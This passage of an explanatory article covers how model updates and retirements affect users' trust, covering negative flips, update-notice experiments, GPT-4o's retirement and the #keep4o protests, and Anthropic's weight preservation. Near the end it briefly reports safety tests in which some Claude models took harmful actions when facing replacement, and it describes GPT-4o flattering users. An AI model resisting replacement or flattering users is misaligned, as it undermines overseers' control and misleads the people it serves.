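The method is harder to apply to a general chatbot because it needs training examples with known right answers. A developer can collect these for a task like summarizing conversations, but not for everything people ask ChatGPT. The experiments also used small models, and the Llama versions had seven billion parameters.

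Sheng and Lu's more recent study shows that negative flips are still common. It tests six updates to open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. One problem asks how much a teacher earns in a week by giving five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425. Its successor Qwen3, with its reasoning mode turned off, answered $2,925, which counts only one weekday and Saturday.

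On HumanEval, the better known of the two programming tests, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems. Each of the five updates within one model family caused between 10 and 17 negative flips, so at least 8 percent of the old successes became failures each time. These updates were between named releases, and silent updates may cause fewer flips. The researchers took only one answer per question from each version, so some flips may involve problems that the same version would solve on one attempt and fail on another.

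Sheng and Lu wanted to predict which answers would flip, so that a person could check them or the old model could answer instead. Low confidence from the new model was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of how much the two models' word probabilities differed helped more often with harder mathematics and programming, but no single measure was best for every task or update. The answers that flipped were not just those to the questions that were hardest for the old model, so users can't assume that answers to easy questions will stay the same after an update. All of these measures need access to a model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

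### Whether people notice a change

In Marvin's game, players could see from their earnings that something was wrong. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice a change without such clear feedback. The 252 participants used facial recognition to look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each participant did eight searches, and the software randomly chose a Microsoft model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021 for each search. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model had changed.

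They were right 48.9 percent of the time, about the same as chance. This is surprising because the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one returned 20, and the comparison screen displayed both counts.

Participants reported a change after 57.0 percent of the real changes, but they also reported one 61.6 percent of the time when the model had stayed the same. Their reports were therefore almost no help in telling whether the model had changed. If someone had thought there was a 10 percent chance of a change, hearing a participant report one should have lowered that estimate to about 9 percent.

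One likely reason is that nearly every search used a different portrait, and a hard portrait could make a good model look bad. The researchers also asked about changes after every search, which probably encouraged false reports. Ordinary chatbot users aren't asked, so they would presumably report fewer changes of both kinds.

People sensed quality to some extent, rating the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. Their answers about whether the model had changed depended on how accurate the results seemed, but not detectably on the number of results or the waiting time. Someone may therefore have a reasonable sense that today's results are good without being able to tell whether the system has changed since yesterday.

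### What an update notice does to trust

Companies could tell users about every change, but a notice can affect trust regardless of what the update did. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) studied this in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* with 300 people, half of whom identified shapes and half animals. Some items were familiar, such as circles and cats, and others were shapes the researchers had invented or obscure animals such as the markhor. An AI named each item, and participants said whether they thought it was right, without being told the answer.

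The setup resembles a common way of using a chatbot. People could tell almost perfectly whether the AI was right about familiar shapes, but they did no better than chance on invented ones. They used its answers about the familiar shapes to decide whether to trust it on the invented ones. The odds that they would accept its answer about an invented shape were about 1.6 times as high when it had just been right about a familiar one.

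Judging a chatbot's answers on an unfamiliar subject by checking it on a familiar one is reasonable if its accuracy on both rises and falls together, but an update may improve one and worsen the other. GPT-4 improved on some tasks and got worse on others between March and June 2023, so a user who checked it on a familiar subject could have drawn the wrong conclusion about its accuracy on tax questions.

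The AI in Pareek and colleagues' experiment was right 80 percent of the time in the first ten trials, 20 percent in the next ten and 80 percent in the last ten. Before the last ten, four groups each saw a different message from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or an announcement that its model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message.

The AI's fall in accuracy, to the point where it was wrong four times in five, lowered trust on a seven-point scale from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. In the last phase, people who had seen a one-sentence update message trusted the AI about 0.71 points more than those who had seen no message, in both tasks, after adjusting for their earlier trust. This difference was roughly as large as the earlier drop, and average trust among people who had seen the message was higher than before the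 failures.

All five groups saw the same performance in the last phase, so the extra trust came from the message. The message was at least roughly true, because the AI did improve. The experiment had no group in which the AI announced an update but kept performing badly, so it can't show how long the extra trust would last if the errors continued. Only 30 people per task saw each message, though the effect was almost the same size in both tasks.

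The result suggests that notices saying only that a model is new could mislead novices. OpenAI's April 2025 release notes for GPT-4o described an improvement but didn't mention that the updated model flattered users. If people react to such notes as they did in the experiment, they will trust the chatbot more just when their old evidence about it has become weaker.

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) updated an AI and changed the explanations it gave for its recommendations. People were as likely to follow the recommendations as before, but the new explanations could change how much they said they trusted the AI. A survey after a chatbot update could therefore show a change in trust even if people still used its answers the same way.

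### Judging whether an update helped

People may misjudge an update even when they know about it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (*Assessing Policy Updates*, 2025) had people train a game character that moved around a grid, collected colored balls and tried to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the character and corrected its moves, and the software then proposed a new version. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the character worse. They analyzed data from 280 people.

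One group only read that the character had been updated and had to accept the update. The other groups could watch the old and new versions side by side and choose between them. Some saw the two versions play on the board they had just used for corrections, some on a random board, and some on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

The choice of board mattered most when an update was harmful overall. People who saw the board with the biggest difference correctly kept the old version 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for those who saw the familiar board, which is worse than guessing. The published statistics fit 56 correct choices out of 77 and 29 out of 69, so some participants contributed more than one choice. This makes the result a little less certain than the paper's p-value of 0.0002 suggests, but a gap of 31 points is hard to explain by chance.

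The familiar board was misleading because the software had selected the update to match people's corrections on that board. The new version could play that board well and the others badly. A chatbot user who asks for a fix and then retries only the question that went wrong could be misled in the same way. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their demonstrations, so satisfaction did not indicate which demonstration had helped.

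Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they knew how both versions scored on every board. Chatbot users don't have such scores, but a company with a large set of graded questions could publish the ones on which two versions differ most. It would have to include negative flips, the questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, because showing only successes would only encourage people to accept the update.

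The paper also cites a 2020 study by Zhang and others as finding that people often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse. That study's existence is unconfirmed, so the claim should not count as evidence until someone locates the study.

### Mistakes that users never discover

People lose trust when they can see that an AI was wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five confident but wrong answers reduced trust over many later interactions. When the AI was unreliable about only one type of question, people trusted it less on that type. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust generally grew as people saw accurate results, but dropped after they had followed the AI and done worse than they would have on their own.

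Both kinds of adjustment depend on learning whether the answers were right. Suppose an update has turned one in eight of the answers a person relies on from right to wrong, as in the Marvin example. If the person notices every mistake, they have a 74 percent chance of seeing at least one in the next ten answers. If they notice only one mistake in 20, it takes about 213 answers to reach the same chance. At one tax question a week, that would take about four years, and by then several more updates would have replaced the faulty version.

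Players working with Marvin recovered after the harmful update because the game charged them 16 cents for each mistake as soon as they made it. Someone who gets a wrong tax answer from a chatbot may not find out until the tax office writes months later, or may overpay and never find out. The experiment therefore probably understates how long that person would keep relying on what they learned about the chatbot before an update.

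It may also overstate how much users have to lose. Marvin's mistakes followed a simple rule, and the full study found that people learned such rules less easily when the rules had more conditions or the mistakes were partly random. A chatbot's mistakes rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue and square", so many users may never learn where it errs. Those users benefit from an update that raises accuracy on the questions they ask, even if it causes negative flips.

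Most participants in these experiments were also new to the system and used it for one short session in return for a small payment. To study a familiar chatbot, researchers would have to follow people for months, get their consent to unannounced changes, and check answers that the participants could not check themselves. In the closest study here, a second one by Mohanty and colleagues, ten regular users of a photo-identification website kept diaries for two weeks. They could switch between the old and new models, so they too knew which one they were using.

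## The retirement of familiar models and what happens to users' trust

Most people in these experiments had little history with the system they were using. But some ChatGPT users had been talking to GPT-4o for 15 months when OpenAI removed it on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and protests (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). Many used the hashtag #keep4o.

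### Two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI relented within days and brought GPT-4o back as an option, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

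OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on February 13, 2026, this time with a warning, which it gave on January 29. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use the model until April 3 in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because it had built some of what people liked about the model into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That percentage understates demand, because most users could not choose GPT-4o. If, for example, one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT and so had the choice, about 2 percent of those users still chose GPT-4o each day. And 0.1 percent of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025 is half a million people.

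GPT-5.5 had a much shorter life. Quartz (2026) reported that it reached paying subscribers in April 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that OpenAI would remove it from those products on October 14 but let developers keep using it through the API. The removal seems to have gone ahead. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's notes, has an entry for that date in which OpenAI announces the retirement and says API access is unchanged.

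GPT-5.5 lasted about six months in ChatGPT, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Someone who asked it one tax question a week would have had about 25 answers to judge it by.

In late November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ChatGPT on December 23. The company said it would generally retire models two generations old to free up computing power for newer ones, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). Users protested again, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

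### What people wrote after two updates

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied such reactions among users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companionship app. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two apps, written in the 30 days before and after a major update to each. They published the study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and Boles (2026) summarizes it in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

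In a February 2023 update, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adults outside Italy also lost the feature, and some took the change as a romantic rejection. The ChatGPT update was the launch of GPT-5.

| Update | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about loss that mention mental health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
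| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common in both places. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

These are percentages of posts, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. If the number of non-negative posts had stayed the same, the number of negative posts would have roughly quadrupled for Replika and doubled for ChatGPT. Newcomers who joined the forums to complain could have written some of those additional posts, even if no regular member had become unhappier.

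De Freitas also notes that Reddit posters are self-selected and more likely to be heavy users, and he expects them to react more strongly than the average person. The mental health figures come from words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which people use loosely, so the figures are not clinical assessments.

The study is good evidence that both updates upset many people on these forums. It is much weaker evidence about whether they trusted the new version's answers, because someone might post negatively out of grief, or to complain about a wrong answer or the missing menu option.

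### Losing a companion and losing know-how

Users who lose a familiar model can lose a manner they liked, such as its warmth or sense of humor. They can also lose their knowledge of when to rely on it, which they built up by seeing where it succeeded and failed.

The second loss can do harm even if the new model is just as accurate. Suppose a user asks 80 questions about income tax and 20 about pensions. The old model gets 3 percent of the income tax answers and 30 percent of the pension answers wrong, which makes 8.4 errors on average. The user has learned this pattern and has an accountant check every pension answer, so only 2.4 errors get through. The new model also makes 8.4 errors, but at the same rate in both subjects. If the user still has only the pension answers checked, 6.7 errors get through, nearly three times as many.

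Research on the #keep4o campaign documents users' loss of a familiar model much better than their loss of trust. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025, and two researchers coded all of them. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13 percent described practical dependence on it, and about 6 percent did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few very active people may have strongly influenced these figures.

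In some of the posts about practical dependence, users describe losing know-how. They had learned the model's quirks, worked out prompts that suited it and built routines around its output. One user who had worked with it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Others complained that GPT-5 was less creative or less reliable. Those complaints are about the new model and don't show that the users had known when to trust the old one.

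*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and uses 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, sorted by the language model GPT-4o mini. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, and 31 percent cited its style or the quality of its responses. Only 11 percent mentioned personalized help or a history of working together, the category closest to practical know-how, and most of those posts also cited the relationship.

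"Trust" in the largest category mostly means emotional safety. Someone can feel safe confiding in a chatbot without knowing how often it answers tax questions correctly.

Neither study tested what users knew about GPT-4o's mistakes, so neither can show how much of that knowledge users lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares the psychological safety of successive GPT models, reports finding no earlier published study that measured the claims behind the campaign. The closest measurement of that loss is still the game with Marvin, in which players' scores fell after an update changed where the mistakes occurred. A similar study of a chatbot could ask regular users, before and after a retirement, which answers they would accept without checking, and count how many of those were wrong.

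Complaints are also a poor way to find this kind of loss, because a user who notices within minutes that a new model sounds colder may take months to discover that an old habit of checking no longer catches its errors.

### What a retirement notice tells users

One advantage of a named retirement over a silent update is that people know their experience is out of date and when it became so. A subscriber who used GPT-5.5 until October 14 knows that any later answer came from a different model and can recheck the things that matter.

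OpenAI communicated the retirement of GPT-4o more openly than it did a change to GPT-5.2 Thinking. In its January 2026 announcement about GPT-4o, the company promised that "we'll always be clear about what's changing and when". It had accidentally cut the Extended reasoning level of GPT-5.2 Thinking 19 days earlier, and did not explain the cut until February 4.

But retirement is only the last of many changes to a model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so people who had used it from the start had used at least six versions by the time OpenAI retired it. Yet Lai found that they described it as a single, irreplaceable personality. The updates may have preserved what these users valued, or the constant name may have made the differences easier to overlook. We can't tell which from the posts, because OpenAI changed the name and the model at the same time.

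Some members of the campaign did notice the model changing under its old name, and their trouble with it started well before its retirement. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 4,540 posts were mainly about routing, safety measures and other changes to how the model behaved, and 3,861 were mainly about how OpenAI handled the model's removal and replacement.

A notice also means little to people who don't know which model they use. OpenAI moved free ChatGPT users from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, so the retirement of GPT-5.5 in October came too late to warn them of the change.

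### Whether trust moves to the new model

ChatGPT makes it easy to overlook a model's retirement. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 on June 12, 2026, existing conversations continued with the matching GPT-5.5 model, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 as well four months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* warns that "outputs may differ" when people continue older chats, but it doesn't tell them what differences to look for.

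Users can also bring back some of the old manner. In the post that announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI pointed them to settings for a friendlier tone and for more warmth or enthusiasm. These settings help with the first kind of loss but may make the second harder to notice, because a new model that sounds like the old one can feel like the source that earned the user's trust even if it makes different mistakes.

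Users protesting the retirement of GPT-5.6 said that moving their files and settings did not restore the conversational rhythm they were used to, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発*.

A similar name is weak evidence of similar answers. GPT-6 Luna scored lower than GPT-5.6 Luna on OpenAI's main set of health questions. GPT-5 Instant's behavior toward distressed users apparently reversed in the autumn of 2025, though its name stayed the same. Version numbers show the order in which a company released its models, but not how much of the earlier training, or how many of the earlier mistakes, carried over to the new model.

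It is unclear whether most users judge a new model afresh or carry over their judgment of the old one. Some people in Lai's study said they had to start again, and one compared using a new model to "meeting a new person". *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) covers, among other subjects, how people instead try to recover a companion they have lost. It draws on more than 41,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners, a survey of 43 people, and interviews. Both groups were unusually attached to a particular chatbot, so they are a poor guide to how other users respond.

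OpenAI reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2. Many people use whatever model the company selects for them, so this doesn't show that users had tested GPT-5.2 and found it reliable. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, a one-sentence message about an update raised trust, which suggests that some users will trust a new model more than its record justifies.

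Users can also trust a new model too little. On every measure OpenAI published for the August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. Someone who distrusted the new model's facts because they disliked its tone would have been using the wrong evidence. The sensible response to a retirement depends on what the old record was about. Experience of a model's warmth is of little use if its replacement lacks that warmth, but a record of sound tax answers still deserves some weight, especially if the new model gives the same answers to a few saved questions.

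### What users can do with a notice period

A notice period is most useful when the old and new models are available together, because users can then ask both the same questions. A silent update doesn't allow this comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) gives the notice periods for two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5. The last column of the table shows how many questions a day someone would have to ask each model to finish a 110-question comparison, which is about enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 10 to 20 percent.

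| Model | Date set for leaving ChatGPT | Notice | Questions a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | February 13, 2026 | 15 days | About 7 |
| GPT-4.5 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days | About 4 |
| o3 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | October 14, 2026 | About three weeks | About 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 23, 2026 | About a month | About 4 |

A determined subscriber could manage the test in 90 days, but hardly in 15. Someone would still have to check the answers. A user who can't do that could at least count the questions on which the two models disagree and take only those to an accountant. Free users can't make the comparison because only paying customers can choose older models.

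Longer notice costs the company money and delays any benefit from the new model for people who put off switching.

### Continued access and stored weights

Some customers get more time with an old model than others. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying subscribers could keep GPT-5.3 for another three months. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that administrators in workplaces and universities can turn on older models during a transition, but only until OpenAI removes them. Organizations therefore have the most say, and they are also the most likely to employ someone who can check the answers.

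A retired model usually stays available longer through the API, but the API version may differ from the one people used in the app. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which gave developers the version that ChatGPT used, shut down on February 17, 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Users with some technical skill could still reach GPT-4o through the API after that, but its newest fixed snapshot dates from November 2024 and lacks every later update. Even the alias had behaved differently from the app in tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

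Reddit users have suggested that OpenAI keep a separate menu for old models and, if necessary, limit their use or charge extra for them. A fee would show how much the remaining users value a model, but it would have to cover a fixed cost shared by fewer people every month. In *On model weight preservation*, haggstrom quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

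In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each model it retires, including an interview with the model. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

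Anthropic counts the loss to users who value a particular model as a drawback of retiring it. It also cites research, the models' possible welfare, and safety tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

Stored weights don't help those users unless the company runs the model again. Anthropic is exploring ways to restore access if that becomes cheaper and simpler, thezvi notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, but it has not promised to. The weights could still serve as evidence. If OpenAI has kept the weights of the flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o, it could let outside researchers measure how often that version gave dangerous advice, which nobody outside the company can do now. To reproduce what users saw, the researchers would also need the system prompt, the memory system and the settings from that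 week.

### The case for withdrawing a model people like

Popularity can be a reason to keep a model, but GPT-4o was popular partly because of a flaw, its flattery of users. In the chat app, it scored about three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behavior in delusion tests by Kirgis and colleagues. OpenAI also listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

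Users' attachment to a familiar model makes it harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to fight its removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that there is limited time to regulate a model's behavior before attachment becomes widespread. This is a reason to act early, but people also defend models because they are useful, and a protest alone doesn't show that a model has manipulated anyone. One user who objected to losing GPT-5.6 said it was the only model they could use for cybersecurity research.

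Abrupt withdrawal can also harm some of the same people. If GPT-4o's most attached users included vulnerable people, removing it overnight took away something they relied on. De Freitas says attachment to an AI can make people more resilient and isn't a problem in itself, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it cited low use and better successors rather than the safety argument, and it left the model available to developers. It had also let subscribers keep using GPT-4o for six months after the first protest. During that time it began sending some of their emotional conversations to other models. This probably made GPT-4o safer to keep, but subscribers who had fought to keep a familiar model could no longer be sure it was answering them.
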